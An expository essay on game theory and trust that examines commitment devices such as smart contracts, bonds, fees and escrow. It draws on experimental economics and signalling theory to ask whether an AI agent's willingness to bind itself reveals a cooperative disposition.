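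*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) illustrates the danger with the letters that an incoming British prime minister writes to submarine commanders, telling them what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate is meant to deter an attack, but it would provoke one from an enemy that could read the letters and had already ordered its own submarines to attack if the letters called for retaliation.

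They also give a smaller example with the same structure as the threat above. One agent has a coin and can hand it over or keep it, and the other can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Without contracts, the first agent keeps its coin because nobody would carry out the threat. If the second agent can bind itself to retaliate, it gets the coin.

B can defend itself with a contract of its own only if it deploys that contract first. If B has already removed its option to pay, carrying out the threat would cost A 1 and gain it nothing, so A leaves B alone. If A is first, it can deploy a contract that harms B unless B deploys one particular contract, the one that pays 2. B would then trigger the harm by binding itself never to pay. A's contract doesn't have to work out what B's contract would do because, as Landis and Schwartzbach observe, it only has to check whether B deployed the exact text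 demanded. The matching program uses the same shortcut to support honest exchange.

Which agent is first may have little to do with the agents themselves. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (2023) explains that the order depends on the blockchain's consensus protocol (the procedure its computers use to agree on what to record next) and may be partly random. A and B could be equally able and ruthless, and one would still end up with 3 and the other with −1.

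Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if adding commitments, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. The simplest example is a game whose equilibrium is every player's favourite outcome, so nobody can gain from a threat. They also prove that if a game is resilient when a given number of players can commit, it is also resilient when fewer can.

For games with two players who see every earlier move, there is a quick test. The analyst works out which outcomes A can force on B by threatening something worse:

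threaten(X, Y) = all outcomes x in X for which some outcome y in Y is worse for B than x.

Let X contain the outcome in which B pays, (3, −1), and let Y contain the two in which B refuses, (1, 1) and (0, −3). Since −3 is worse for B than −1, A can force the payment. The analyst then repeats the calculation with B leading and checks whether either result differs from the original equilibrium. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, so in practice no known method can solve large cases in a reasonable time. The designer of a marketplace for many agents may therefore be unable to check whether commitments will disrupt it.

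Commitments can make players better off in a game that isn't resilient, as in the hospitals' Prisoner's Dilemma. If only one hospital can deploy a contract, both still cheat. If both can, the first can deploy a contract that makes it honest exactly when the other's contract guarantees honesty, and each saves 3 instead of 1. In the theory, both this change and the extorted coin are cases of an equilibrium moving because players could bind themselves.

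An escrow mechanism built for honest trade can still be open to attack. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two published mechanisms that hold a payment until a sale is complete. One is resilient, but in the other the seller can deploy a strategy that forces the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item that actually arrived, so the buyer loses its deposit.

Commitments can also help everyone who makes them while hurting someone else. In earlier work, Landis and Schwartzbach studied users who pay a miner, the operator who assembles the next block of a blockchain, to include their transactions. The first user to commit could get its own transaction included for free and force the rest into a lottery for the remaining space. All the users benefited, but the miner lost the fees and would see their cooperation as collusion.

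### Whose ability it is

Much of an agent's ability to bind itself comes from outside the agent, though the examples so far have treated it as the agent's own. Imagine two copies of the same language model. One runs on an office computer with no access to money. The other runs on hardware that supports attestation, and its operator has given it a wallet holding $50,000. Only the second can make a sizable verifiable commitment, and that difference comes entirely from their operators. The two copies have identical parameters, so given the same instructions and circumstances, they would cheat equally often when nothing bound them.

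Schelling made a similar observation about companies, whose legal privileges include the right to be sued. That right is useful to the company itself because it gives the company the power to make a promise. Without it, a company would find it hard to borrow or to sign contracts. The law gives this power to honest and dishonest companies alike.

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä examines how future AI systems might acquire commitment ability, which she defines as an agent's ability to give others a model of its future behaviour that matches its own model of itself, or its real intentions. This definition is broader than the usual one because it covers transparency as well as binding. It is also neutral, since an agent that fully intends to carry out a threat, and can show others that it does, has a great deal of commitment ability.

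She doubts that the ability will automatically grow with intelligence. Two programs can check each other if their code is compact and readable, but modern AI systems are large and opaque, and they may differ from each other far more than people do. Early systems might therefore be very capable but bad at making commitments until someone redesigns them to be easier to inspect. The alternatives she considers mostly rely on other parties. Several agents could jointly build an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of them to judge whether each one is sincere. Agents could also rely on chains of trust. If A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C from past dealings, A and C can verify an agreement through B.

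In that last case, C would lose its ability to convince A if B shut down, even though C itself had not changed. Leskelä expects commitment ability to vary between pairs of agents, depending on their location, history and similarity. An inspector therefore often couldn't record it as a fixed property of a model.

An agent needs skill to see which commitment would make a difference and to state it correctly, but a coercive agent needs the same skill. The benefits mostly go to the user. In an example from *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, two friends, Rita and Robert, have AI assistants choosing a restaurant for them. Rita loves Japanese food and Robert prefers Italian. If Rita's assistant commits first to a Japanese restaurant, Robert can go along with it or eat elsewhere. Over time he may come to trust Rita less, and neither of them may realise that her assistant is to blame. The study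 calls this coercion. That is a strong word for a choice of restaurant, but the study also imagines the two as elected representatives dividing public money between schools and social care.

### Devices that favour agreements

The strongest part of the neutral view is that an agent's ability to bind itself doesn't reveal what it will do with that ability. The claim that the ability serves threats *equally* well is easier to dispute, because some commitment devices are much more useful for agreements than for threats.

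A contract that takes effect only when both sides sign it is the clearest example. Suppose A and B have no other device, and A drafts a contract under which it will harm B unless B pays 2. B won't sign, because it keeps 1 without the contract and would end up with −1 or −3 under it. But the two hospitals would both sign a contract that raised their savings from 1 to 3. Requiring two signatures lets each side reject any contract that would leave it worse off than having none. This fits Williamson's account, in which credible commitments are reciprocal acts that protect a relationship, while credible threats are moves that one side makes alone.

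Leskelä extends the argument to verification. Many ways of proving one's intentions require some work from the other party, such as inspecting code or helping to set up an arbitrator. A trading partner has a reason to do that work, but the target of a threat doesn't and may refuse to listen. Leskelä therefore thinks committing to cooperation will be much more feasible than committing to extortion. Human institutions already have a similar asymmetry, since a contract to hurt someone who refuses to pay is unenforceable.

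Leskelä makes an exception for simple automatic devices. These are easy to understand from the outside, but they are better suited to destructive threats than to complicated trades, which they are often too crude to express. Her example is the nuclear control system that the Soviet Union is thought to have built during the Cold War, which sensor readings alone could trigger. She also mentions that unusual weather has led to mistaken near-launches. If an automatic threat is triggered by mistake, it causes harm that was never supposed to happen.

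Public smart contracts fall in between. Anyone can deploy one without another party's consent, and the target of a threat can read it without the sender's help. An agent that never looked at the blockchain would be hard to threaten this way, but one that trades there can't easily avoid looking.

So the two-signature reply holds where every available device needs both signatures and neither side can do much harm without a contract. It weakens quickly outside those conditions. If A has even one device that it can use alone, A can bind itself to harm B unless B signs a contract to pay 2. B will sign, and the agreement will be valid and have both signatures. The second signature can even help A, because a joint contract can conveniently include the assurance B needs before it will pay.

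Requiring both parties to sign doesn't prevent hard bargains either. The second hospital would sign the lopsided deal because it would get 1.2 instead of 1. The requirement also protects only the people who sign. Two suppliers could gladly sign a contract to keep prices high, and the hospitals that buy from them couldn't block it because the contract wouldn't need their signatures.

Another reply is that the ability might do more good than harm overall if everyone has it. If B can commit to retaliate as easily as A can commit to attack, the two threats may cancel out and leave both with 1, while the gains from honest exchange remain. This depends on the two being evenly matched, which they often won't be if one operator has a larger account or a faster connection. Each must also see the other's commitment in time. If B binds itself never to pay just as A binds itself to punish refusal, A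 ends up with 0 and B with −3. Even if the reply succeeds, it is a reason to make the ability widely available, and the more agents have it, the less anyone can learn about a particular agent from its having it.

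## The view that binding replaces a cooperative disposition

Some people who design systems for AI agents want commitment devices to make cooperation the better choice for any competent agent, so that nobody needs to know which agents have a good character. They would not mind if an agent's ability to bind itself revealed little about its character.

A contract that moves money between the two hospitals would do this. Suppose it requires a cheat to pay an honest partner 2.5. Cheating an honest partner now brings 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 from honesty. Being honest with a cheat brings 0 + 2.5 = 2.5, more than the 1 from cheating back. As with the two bonds, honesty is now each agent's best choice whatever its character, so someone who watched a selfish agent and a well-meaning one keep a hundred such contracts still couldn't tell which was which.

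### Why designers might not want to rely on goodwill

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, note that developers already try to make language models more cooperative by prompting them, for instance with a prosocial persona, or by finetuning them on moral decisions. Both methods depend on users or developers wanting a cooperative agent, and a firm that benefits from an exploitative one can skip them. Competition may also work against goodwill, because agents that learn independently in one-off dilemmas tend to end up defecting, and recent studies have found that models trained to reason cooperate less. Tewolde and colleagues therefore look for "morality-agnostic" mechanisms, which can produce cooperation even among agents that care only about their own payoffs.

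They set an exact standard for such a mechanism. Whenever every player prefers some outcome, such as both hospitals being honest, to an equilibrium of the original game, such as both cheating, the mechanism must make the better outcome achievable in an equilibrium of the enlarged game. It may not remove any of the original moves or add value from outside. The hospitals' contract fits, since the 2.5 that one loses goes to the other. The standard requires only that a good equilibrium exists, so agents that draft contracts badly or refuse to sign them can still fail to reach it.

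Another reason is that an agent acts on behalf of its user. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, point out that people who share their bank details with an agent don't want it to give freely to charity, or to accept a bad deal because the other side asked nicely. In their view, an agent should put its user first and cooperate when both sides benefit. They also doubt that reputation will make agents keep their promises, because people can start and shut down agents at will. A contract lets two such agents work together without either having to be generous.

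### Assurance and trust

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi distinguished two reasons for expecting good conduct. Assurance is the belief that the other party will not cheat because it has no incentive to, while trust is the belief that it would not cheat even if it had one. A hospital whose partner has posted a large enough bond has assurance even if it does not trust the partner.

*More Order with Less Law* (Bohnet, Frey and Huck, 2001) reports that Yamagishi and two co-authors used this idea to explain why Japanese participants in experiments were less trusting and less trustworthy than American ones. They argued that contract enforcement and other sources of assurance are more common in Japan. If so, a society can do a lot of business on assurance while its members have little trust in strangers. The two countries differ in many other ways, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

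Sitkin and Roth make a similar distinction within organisations in *Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic “Remedies” for Trust/Distrust*. They argue that formal rules and contracts address doubts about whether someone will do a task reliably, but not doubts about whether that person shares one's values. This would explain why such measures often fail to restore trust.

### What happens when a contract ends

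Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan (2002) studied what people infer about a partner who is under contract. In their game, as Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes it, one participant received $8 and could either keep it or pass it to a second, in which case it tripled to $24. The second could then split the money equally or keep $20 and return $4. A first participant interested only in money would pass the $8 if the chance of an equal split were above one half.

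Participants played four rounds. Some heard that the second person had chosen a binding contract and then, after two rounds, that this person had rejected it. Others never had contracts. Everyone with a contract passed on the money, but only about 40% did so after the rejection. Among those who never had contracts, about 86% passed it on at the start, with no similar fall in the third round. Malhotra and Murnighan concluded that binding contracts had kept people from seeing a partner's cooperation as a sign of trustworthiness.

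That reading is plausible, but the fall to 40% probably overstates how much the first two rounds under contract kept trust from developing. The participants had also just learned that their partner had turned down a contract, which is itself a reason for suspicion, and nobody in the comparison group received such news.

Kuwabara describes a growing body of research that supports the same conclusion. When enforcement is strong and conspicuous, people may attribute cooperation to incentives instead of goodwill, and they are less trusting once the enforcement is gone. Robbins (2016) likewise argues that constraints increase trust only to the extent that people attribute a partner's trustworthiness to the situation. Malhotra and Murnighan suggest using non-binding contracts, such as verbal promises. These set expectations but leave each side free to break the promise, so keeping it is some evidence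 of good character.

WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* describes a study by Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger that challenges common assumptions about contracts and trust. Contracts may build trust by making clear who has to do what, so that the partners can learn about each other as they work. This may be compatible with the findings from the $8 game, because a business contract leaves many choices open, whereas the game's contract settled the only one that mattered.

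### When enforcement is only partly effective

Bohnet and colleagues measured how people behave under contracts of different strength, using 154 participants at Berkeley and Harvard. The first player could stay out, which gave both players 50 cents, or enter a contract. If the second player kept it, each got $1.50. If the second player broke it, chance decided whether it would be enforced. With enforcement, the first player still got $1.50 and the second got $1.20 after legal costs. Without it, the first got 20 cents and the second $2.50. The average payoffs from a broken contract were therefore:

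| Chance of enforcement | Second player's payoff from breaking the contract | First player's payoff if the second breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $2.37 | $0.33 |
| 50% | $1.85 | $0.85 |
| 90% | $1.33 | $1.37 |

When a contract has a 90% chance of being enforced, even a selfish second player does better by keeping it, because keeping it earns $1.50 and breaking it earns $1.33 on average. Honest and selfish players therefore behave alike, and Bohnet and colleagues call preferences irrelevant in this case.

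At 50%, breaking the contract is profitable. The first player should still enter, because even a partner who is certain to cheat leaves her with 85 cents instead of 50. She has no reason to care whom she deals with, so cheats get as many contracts as honest players and earn more from them. At 10%, she should enter only if she expects her partner to be honest, so honest players get the contracts.

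Bohnet and colleagues assume that preferences become more common when the people who hold them earn more. Their model predicts that honesty will decline under medium enforcement and spread under weak enforcement. The second prediction holds only if the players who move first can recognise honest partners reasonably well. If the signs of honesty are too unreliable, cheats do better under weak enforcement too.

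Every session had three opening rounds at one of the three enforcement levels, followed by six at 10%. One session opened at 90%, and in each of those rounds 12 of its 14 second players kept their contracts. When enforcement dropped to 10% in the next round, nine first players still entered, and seven of their nine partners broke the contract. Behavior under strong enforcement was a very poor guide to behavior under weak enforcement, though this was a single small session.

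Honesty then recovered in the five sessions that matched players at random, where the share of contracts kept rose from 41% in the fourth round to 77% in the ninth. Of 69 second players, 33 changed from breaking contracts to keeping them, and only four switched in other ways. The share was highest in the last round, when keeping a contract could no longer encourage others to keep entering. That motive might have influenced behavior in earlier rounds, because participants saw the group's overall results after each one. In a control session with fixed pairs, by contrast, all eight pairs cooperated in the eighth round and none did in the ninth.

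Bohnet and colleagues take this as evidence that the participants' preferences had changed. But the experiment lasted about 45 minutes, a short time for values to change, and participants may instead have learned what the rest of the group considered acceptable. The lasting harm from medium enforcement also varied between sessions. Two random-matching sessions opened at 50%. In the final round, second players kept two of six contracts at Berkeley and all six at Harvard.

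### A contract that fixes the date but not the quality

The most serious objection to the view that binding commitments can replace a cooperative disposition is that real contracts are incomplete. A partner's disposition still determines what happens in situations the contract doesn't cover.

Suppose a hospital's agent orders surgical gloves for $10,000. A smart contract will pay the supplier after delivery, and the supplier loses a $4,000 bond if the courier's scan shows the gloves arrived after Friday. The contract doesn't mention quality. Good gloves cost the supplier $7,000 and are worth $13,000 to the hospital. Poor ones cost $5,000 and are worth $6,000.

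Any competent supplier will deliver by Friday unless lateness would save it more than $4,000. A selfish one will send poor gloves, because it makes $5,000 on them and only $3,000 on good ones. The hospital gains $3,000 from good gloves and loses $4,000 from poor ones, so it should order only if it thinks the chance of getting good ones is above four in seven (about 57%). The hospital has assurance about the date but has to trust the supplier on quality. Good gloves, unlike punctual delivery, would therefore be evidence of the supplier's disposition.

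Defenders of the view answer that better contracts shrink the gaps. The hospital could add an inspection and make the supplier forfeit the same bond if the gloves fail. Poor gloves bring the supplier an extra $2,000, so the inspection only has to catch them more than half the time to remove the temptation.

In *Trust and Contracts*, D'Acunto, Xie and Yao (2024) found that American consulting contracts became more complete after trust between the parties fell. A long, detailed contract may therefore be a sign that the parties distrust each other.

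However, an inspection covers only what somebody thought to test. A supplier that knows the hospital will look for holes can save money by supplying gloves that perish within a year. Clauses also cost money to write and check, so some gaps won't be worth closing. The parties could instead agree on a broad principle for whatever they failed to foresee. *Building an Equilibrium* (Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues, 2021) compares principles with rules in a trading game whose players know that conditions will change, but not how. The players' agreements are non-binding, so they don't remove the need for good faith.

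The gaps that remain can even become more important as enforcement improves. In *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) set up markets in which seven employers hired from ten workers over fifteen periods. The workers could choose any level of effort, whatever their contract specified. Beforehand, some employers saw examples of past workers who had behaved well, which made them more trusting than employers who saw examples of bad behavior.

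When employers could break their wage promises and couldn't track individual workers, trust had no effect on the gains from trade. When wage promises were binding, trusting employers had an advantage, but it faded. When employers could also track workers' past performance, the advantage was large and stable until near the end. Trusting employers offered high wages, learned which workers responded with high effort, and kept paying those workers well. Distrustful employers offered low wages from the start, so they never learned which workers would respond to high wages with high effort.

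Bartling and colleagues accept that a complete contract would leave no role for trust, so the defenders are right about that extreme case. When a contract is incomplete, stronger enforcement can make it more valuable to know a partner's disposition. Employers' binding wage promises also helped to reveal the workers' disposition. Until employers could commit, fair-minded workers had little reason to work hard for a wage they might never receive, so they looked like selfish ones.

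### From people to AI agents

Kept contracts are weak evidence of character in people, and the same is true for AI agents because the reasoning depends on incentives, not psychology. AI agents also face incomplete contracts. Wyse and colleagues have pairs of language models negotiate over who will pay for which moves on a board. In one version, a judge model turns the deal into structured terms that a program enforces, and an agent that can't make a payment it owes scores zero. In another, the judge keeps the whole conversation and decides at each move whether the deal covers it. The second version can handle vaguer agreements, but the parties depend on the judge's interpretation.

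Agents may be able to negotiate and write contracts with much less effort than people can, which would help close gaps in them. The same skill would help an agent find gaps in a contract that someone else drafted.

Enforcement may have changed the students' motives, but it is less clear that it would change those of AI agents. An agent's parameters usually stay fixed while it trades, although what it reads can still affect how it acts. But Bohnet and colleagues' model could apply to a population of agents even if no single agent changed. If operators kept replacing lower-earning agents with higher-earning ones, medium enforcement would favour agents that break contracts whenever it is profitable. Weak enforcement would favour honest agents only if others could recognise them, which is hard when agents have no lasting identity.

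AI agents may also lack people's tendency to give a partner little credit for cooperating under a contract. Such an agent could mistake a long record of kept contracts for proof of good character, and keep trusting its partner after the last contract expired. To avoid this, it would need to record whether the partner could have gained by cheating in each deal, as well as whether the partner kept its word.

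## Whether binding costs an uncooperative agent more

Keeping a binding contract reveals little about an agent's character, but offering to sign one might reveal more, because the agent is still free to refuse. This depends on whether an agent that hopes to exploit others gives up more by binding itself than an honest agent does, which varies from case to case and can be checked with simple arithmetic.

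### When a costly signal works

In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Spence (1973) asked what an employer can learn about job applicants from their education. In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2, and the employer can't tell which is which. A given amount of education costs the more productive applicants half as much as it costs the others, counting time and effort as well as money.

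Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant would have to spend 1.5 to raise their wage by 1, so they don't get the education. A more productive applicant would spend only 0.75 for the same raise, so they do. The employer then finds that everyone it paid 2 was worth 2, and has no reason to change its policy. Economists say that the signal separates the two types. If education cost everyone the same, all the applicants would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. Economists then say that the types pool.

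A signal separates cooperative agents from uncooperative ones when sending it would leave a cooperative agent better off and an uncooperative agent worse off.

A signal can meet this condition and still be wasteful. In the example, education makes nobody more productive. If the two groups are equally large and employers ignore education, everyone earns the average of 1.5. If employers use education as a signal, the less productive applicants earn 1, and the more productive ones earn 2 but spend 0.75 on education, which leaves them with 1.25. Both groups are therefore worse off with the signal.

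Spence also points out that the cost of a signal can be linked to one kind of ability but not another, so the signal is informative only for some jobs. Bonds have a similar limitation. Posting a large bond costs little for an agent whose owner has idle cash, so willingness to post one may show how rich the owner is but nothing about honesty.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal available to political leaders. Leaders tie their hands by exposing themselves to a penalty, such as public embarrassment at home, that they suffer only if they fail to follow through. They sink costs by paying up front, for example by mobilising troops. An AI agent can tie its hands by posting a bond and sink costs by paying a non-refundable registration fee.

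A bond changes the agent's later incentives, but a fee it has already paid doesn't. The fee can reassure a partner only as evidence about what kind of agent paid it. According to Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, this distinction helped scholars separate commitment from signalling, which they had often confused.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning they don't create or incur costs and then back down when challenged. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. But a leader who does this reveals how much they care about the issue, and a leader can care a great deal about an unfair demand. An agent that binds itself to a threat may be sincere, and will lose nothing if the threat works.

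Quek (2020) noticed in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that the two mechanisms differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does. Combining these two features gives four possible mechanisms, shown here with examples for AI agents.

| | The agent pays whatever it does | The payment depends on the agent's conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **At the start** | Sunk cost: a non-refundable fee | Reducible cost: a deposit that the agent gets back by behaving well |
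| **Later** | Installment cost: a yearly audit | Tied hands: a penalty for breaking a promise |

Strictly speaking, money in escrow is a reducible cost, because it leaves the agent's account at the start. It affects the agent's incentives in the same way as a penalty, but also ties up the money. In Quek's experiments on how credible people find such signals, every mechanism improved credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. Real cases often combine several mechanisms. A foreign military base, for instance, costs money to build and more each year to maintain.

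CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied all four kinds of signal to AI developers and governments. It counts public commitments to test models as tying hands and investments in more interpretable models as a reducible cost. These signals are about the organisations behind AI systems, and a developer that sends them could still build an agent that is selfish in its dealings.

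### A free bond

Suppose one hospital must decide whether to send its supplier list before another hospital's agent replies with its own. If the first hospital doesn't send its list, each hospital saves 1. If it does and the agent replies with an honest list, each saves 3. If the agent replies with a doctored list instead, the agent's hospital saves 5 and the first hospital saves 0. A cooperative agent always replies honestly, while a selfish agent chooses the larger payoff and so sends a doctored list unless something changes the payoffs.

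The sociologist Raub (2004), in *Hostage Posting as a Mechanism of Trust*, analysed games like this one in which the trusted party can first post a "hostage", something valuable that it will lose if it abuses trust. A bond is one example. According to Raub, a hostage can bind the trusted party by reducing its incentive to abuse trust, compensate the other party if it abuses trust anyway, and signal something about the trusted party that the other can't observe.

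A single bond needn't do all three. Suppose the agent posts a bond of 1.5, which goes to the trusting hospital if the list turns out to be false. A selfish agent still exploits the hospital, because 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 is more than 3, so the bond doesn't bind it. But the exploited hospital now gets 1.5, more than the 1 it would get by refusing to deal. It is therefore better off trusting any agent that posts the bond, even one it knows to be selfish. Raub (2009) reports in a later survey of this research, *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, that much of the experimental evidence shows a strong effect of compensation on trust and cooperation.

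As in the original swap, a bond above 2 makes honesty the better choice even for a selfish agent, whether or not the money goes to the other hospital. Suppose that partners trust agents that post a bond of 2.5 and refuse to deal with those that don't, and that posting it is free. Both types then get 3 with the bond and 1 without it, so both post it and send honest lists. A hospital that thought an agent was 40% likely to be selfish before the offer should still think so afterwards.

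Demanding a bigger bond doesn't help distinguish a cooperative agent from a selfish one. An agent that plans to behave honestly expects to get its bond back however large it is, and once the bond is above 2, a selfish agent plans to behave honestly too.

Binding also doesn't cost an uncooperative agent more if honest agents sometimes lose their bonds by accident. Suppose the escrow service mistakes one honest list in ten for a false one. Posting 2.5 and behaving honestly now brings 3 − 0.25 = 2.75 on average, which still beats both exploiting and staying out. Both types face the same risk because they behave in the same way. At this error rate, neither type would post more than 20, because the expected loss would exceed what it gained from being trusted. Raub derives the same kind of upper limit and notes that it is needed only when the trusted party can lose its hostage without doing anything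 wrong.

Experiments with learning agents illustrate this kind of pooling. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained agents to maximise their own long-term rewards. At each step, every agent announces its intended action, looks at the others' announcements and decides whether to commit. The announcements become binding only if all the agents commit. Zhu and colleagues prove that this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In tests on several social dilemmas, their agents earned more than agents trained with other methods, often by making commitments that benefited everyone. The agents were selfish by design, so an observer who took their voluntary commitments as a sign of a cooperative disposition would have been wrong.

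### A fee that the agent can't recover

Suppose instead that an agent can join a registry by paying a nonrefundable fee, and that partners trust the registry's members. Without a bond, a selfish member will exploit its partners. Membership raises a selfish agent's payoff from 1 to 5 and a cooperative agent's from 1 to 3, so the selfish agent would pay up to 4 to join and the cooperative agent at most 2.

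The fee cannot be set so that only cooperative agents join. Any fee below 2 attracts both cooperative and selfish agents, while a fee between 2 and 4 attracts only selfish ones. In the second case, membership would show that an agent is selfish. Partners who understood this would stop trusting members, and then nobody would have a reason to join.

Even if a fee cost a cooperative agent half as much as a selfish one, as the signal did for the better type in Spence's example, it wouldn't separate the two. To keep a selfish agent out, the fee would have to cost it more than 4. The cooperative agent would then pay more than 2, which is more than trust is worth to it. The fee would have to cost the selfish agent more than twice as much as the cooperative one. This requirement is stricter than in Spence's example because his applicants all stood to gain the same raise, whereas an exploiter in the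 trust game gains twice as much from being trusted as an honest agent does.

A registry could make joining sufficiently harder for cheats than for honest agents by examining its members' past dealings, if an agent with a history of cheating would have to forge records that an honest one could hand over. The examination would then keep cheats out, so the registry could charge everyone the same small fee.

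Repeated dealings change the result. Suppose that after each deal there is a 90% chance of another with the same partner, so the two can expect ten deals in all, and that the partner stops trusting an agent that exploits it. A cooperative agent that is trusted throughout can expect to gain 2 × 10 = 20. An agent that plans to exploit the partner at once gains only 4, so a fee of 5 deters it, even if it can return under a new name, because it would have to pay again each time. But a patient selfish agent will pay the 5. Exploiting its partner today would gain it an extra 2 but lose it an expected 18 from later deals, so it behaves honestly until it learns that the relationship is about to end. The same incentive can lead selfish agents to cooperate in repeated encounters without any bond. Spence considered a different setting, in which people enter the market too rarely to build a reputation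 and costly signals take its place.

### When some partners don't ask for a bond

In the free-bond example, an agent without a bond had nobody to exploit. Real partners are likely to vary, and some will trust an agent without a bond. Let f be the share of partners who do, and suppose that every partner trusts an agent with a bond above 2. An unbound selfish agent gets 5 from the partners who trust it and 1 from the rest, for an average of 1 + 4f. An unbound cooperative agent averages 1 + 2f. Either type gets 3 if it posts the bond.

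| Share of partners who trust unbound agents | Selfish agent, unbound | Cooperative agent, unbound | Either agent, bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 50% | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 75% | 4 | 2.5 | 3 |

The cooperative agent prefers to bind itself as long as some partners would otherwise turn it away. The selfish agent prefers to bind itself only when f is below 50%, because above that it does better by looking for trusting partners to exploit. If half of all agents are cooperative, an observer who sees an agent post a free bond should be certain that the agent is cooperative when f is 75%, but only 50% confident when f is 25%.

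The bond and the agents are the same in both situations, and only the opportunities differ. Willingness to bind is therefore most informative when the agent could have exploited someone without binding itself, so an observer needs to know something about the agent's other potential partners to interpret an offer. A tester, however, can set f deliberately.

If arranging the bond costs something, the types can separate at lower values of f as well. When f is 25%, binding raises a selfish agent's payoff by 1 and a cooperative agent's by 1.5, so if the arrangement costs 1.2, only cooperative agents bind. In general, with a cost of k, the types separate when

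2 − 4f < k < 2 − 2f.

A non-refundable cost is useless by itself, but it works here because the bond prevents the selfish agent from getting 5. The result is wasteful, as education is in Spence's example. Cooperative agents keep 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 and selfish ones get 2, but both would get 3 if the bond were free.

Raub's fuller model leads to a similar conclusion. In it, the trusted party can be reliable or unreliable, and a hostage can signal reliability only if the reliable type loses less by posting it. Raub's main example is a newly hired professional who buys a house near the office. The purchase weakens the employee's bargaining position with any distant employer that makes an offer. Only someone who expects such offers loses anything by this, so the current employer can infer from the purchase that the employee probably expects none.

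However, a "reliable" employee in this model is one who has no opportunity to leave, whether or not they are loyal. Raub says that a model in which reliable people are held back by their own values would give similar results, but the employer sees the same house purchase in either case. An AI agent's offer to bind itself might likewise show that it has little to give up because it has no chance to exploit anyone. Its owner might, for example, restrict it to a marketplace where every partner demands a bond.

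A high value of f can also be hard to sustain. If every cooperative agent posts a bond and no selfish agent does, then every unbound agent is selfish, and a hospital that trusts one gets 0 when it could have had 1. As hospitals learn this, f falls. Once it drops below one half, selfish agents start posting free bonds too, and a bond no longer helps hospitals tell the two kinds of agent apart.

The signal can last longer if some honest agents have no way to bind themselves. Suppose 60 of 100 agents are cooperative, but half of those 60 have no access to escrow. The unbound agents are then 30 cooperative and 40 selfish ones. A hospital that trusts one of them at random expects to save 3 × 30/70, or about 1.3. A hospital that would otherwise save 1 will take that risk, but one that would otherwise save 1.5 will insist on a bond. So f can stay high, and bonds can remain informative, because many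 honest agents can't post them. Giving every agent an escrow account would remove this source of information, even though it might lead to more honest deals.

The 30 honest agents without escrow would look worse than they are. So would honest agents that could post a bond but value their flexibility, which Raub lists among the things a party gives up by posting a hostage. An agent whose suppliers often change prices without notice might reasonably refuse to guarantee a list of quotes, so its refusal is weaker evidence against it than it would be in the bare model.

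### What people conclude from a voluntary bond

In *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events*, Nakayachi and Watabe (2005) tested what people actually infer, as opposed to what the arithmetic implies they should. They compared hostages that a company or person volunteered with identical ones that someone else demanded. In each of their three experiments, they removed the hostage before the final measurement of trust, so that participants couldn't rely on it to keep the other party honest.

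In the first experiment, 198 Japanese students read a real newspaper article about a musical instrument maker that had recalled electric pianos because of a risk of electric shock. They then read that the company had accepted inspections by an outside committee and had promised to close the factory if the committee found any deception by management. Half read that the company had offered this itself, and half that it had agreed after the government and consumer groups demanded it. In both versions, the committee inspected the factory repeatedly, found no problems and disbanded. On a five-point scale, students rated the company's motives, such as honesty and concern for consumers, at 3.81 on average when it had volunteered and 2.77 when it had given in to demands. They also thought the company was more competent and less likely to cause another incident when it had volunteered.

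This experiment couldn't show whether volunteering for inspections had raised trust or whether giving in to them had lowered it. The second experiment, with 313 students, measured trust before and after, and added a group that didn't read about any inspections. The company was a fast-food chain that had used chicken from Thailand during an outbreak of bird flu.

| | Chain volunteered | Chain gave in to demands | No inspections |
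| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating of the chain's motives afterwards | 3.35 | 2.65 | 2.48 |
| Change from the rating beforehand | −0.02 | −0.70 | −0.86 |
| Intention to eat there in future | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.33 |

Volunteering for inspections brought the chain's reputation for good motives back almost to where it had started. Giving in to demands for them left it about as damaged as doing nothing, and the small difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. But the students were no more willing to eat at the chain when it had volunteered than when others had imposed the inspections, and they didn't think another incident was any less likely. Nakayachi and Watabe suggest that taste, convenience and similar factors may have hidden an effect on willingness to eat there.

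They therefore ran a third experiment with real money. Each of 44 students received 500 yen, then worth about $5, and could give any part of it to a second player, who was actually an experimenter. The second player would leave the room, have the money tripled, and then either return to split everything equally or keep it all. Before the student decided how much to give, the second player left a wallet and mobile phone in the room, either voluntarily or on another experimenter's instructions. These items were worth more to a student than anything the second player could gain by not returning.

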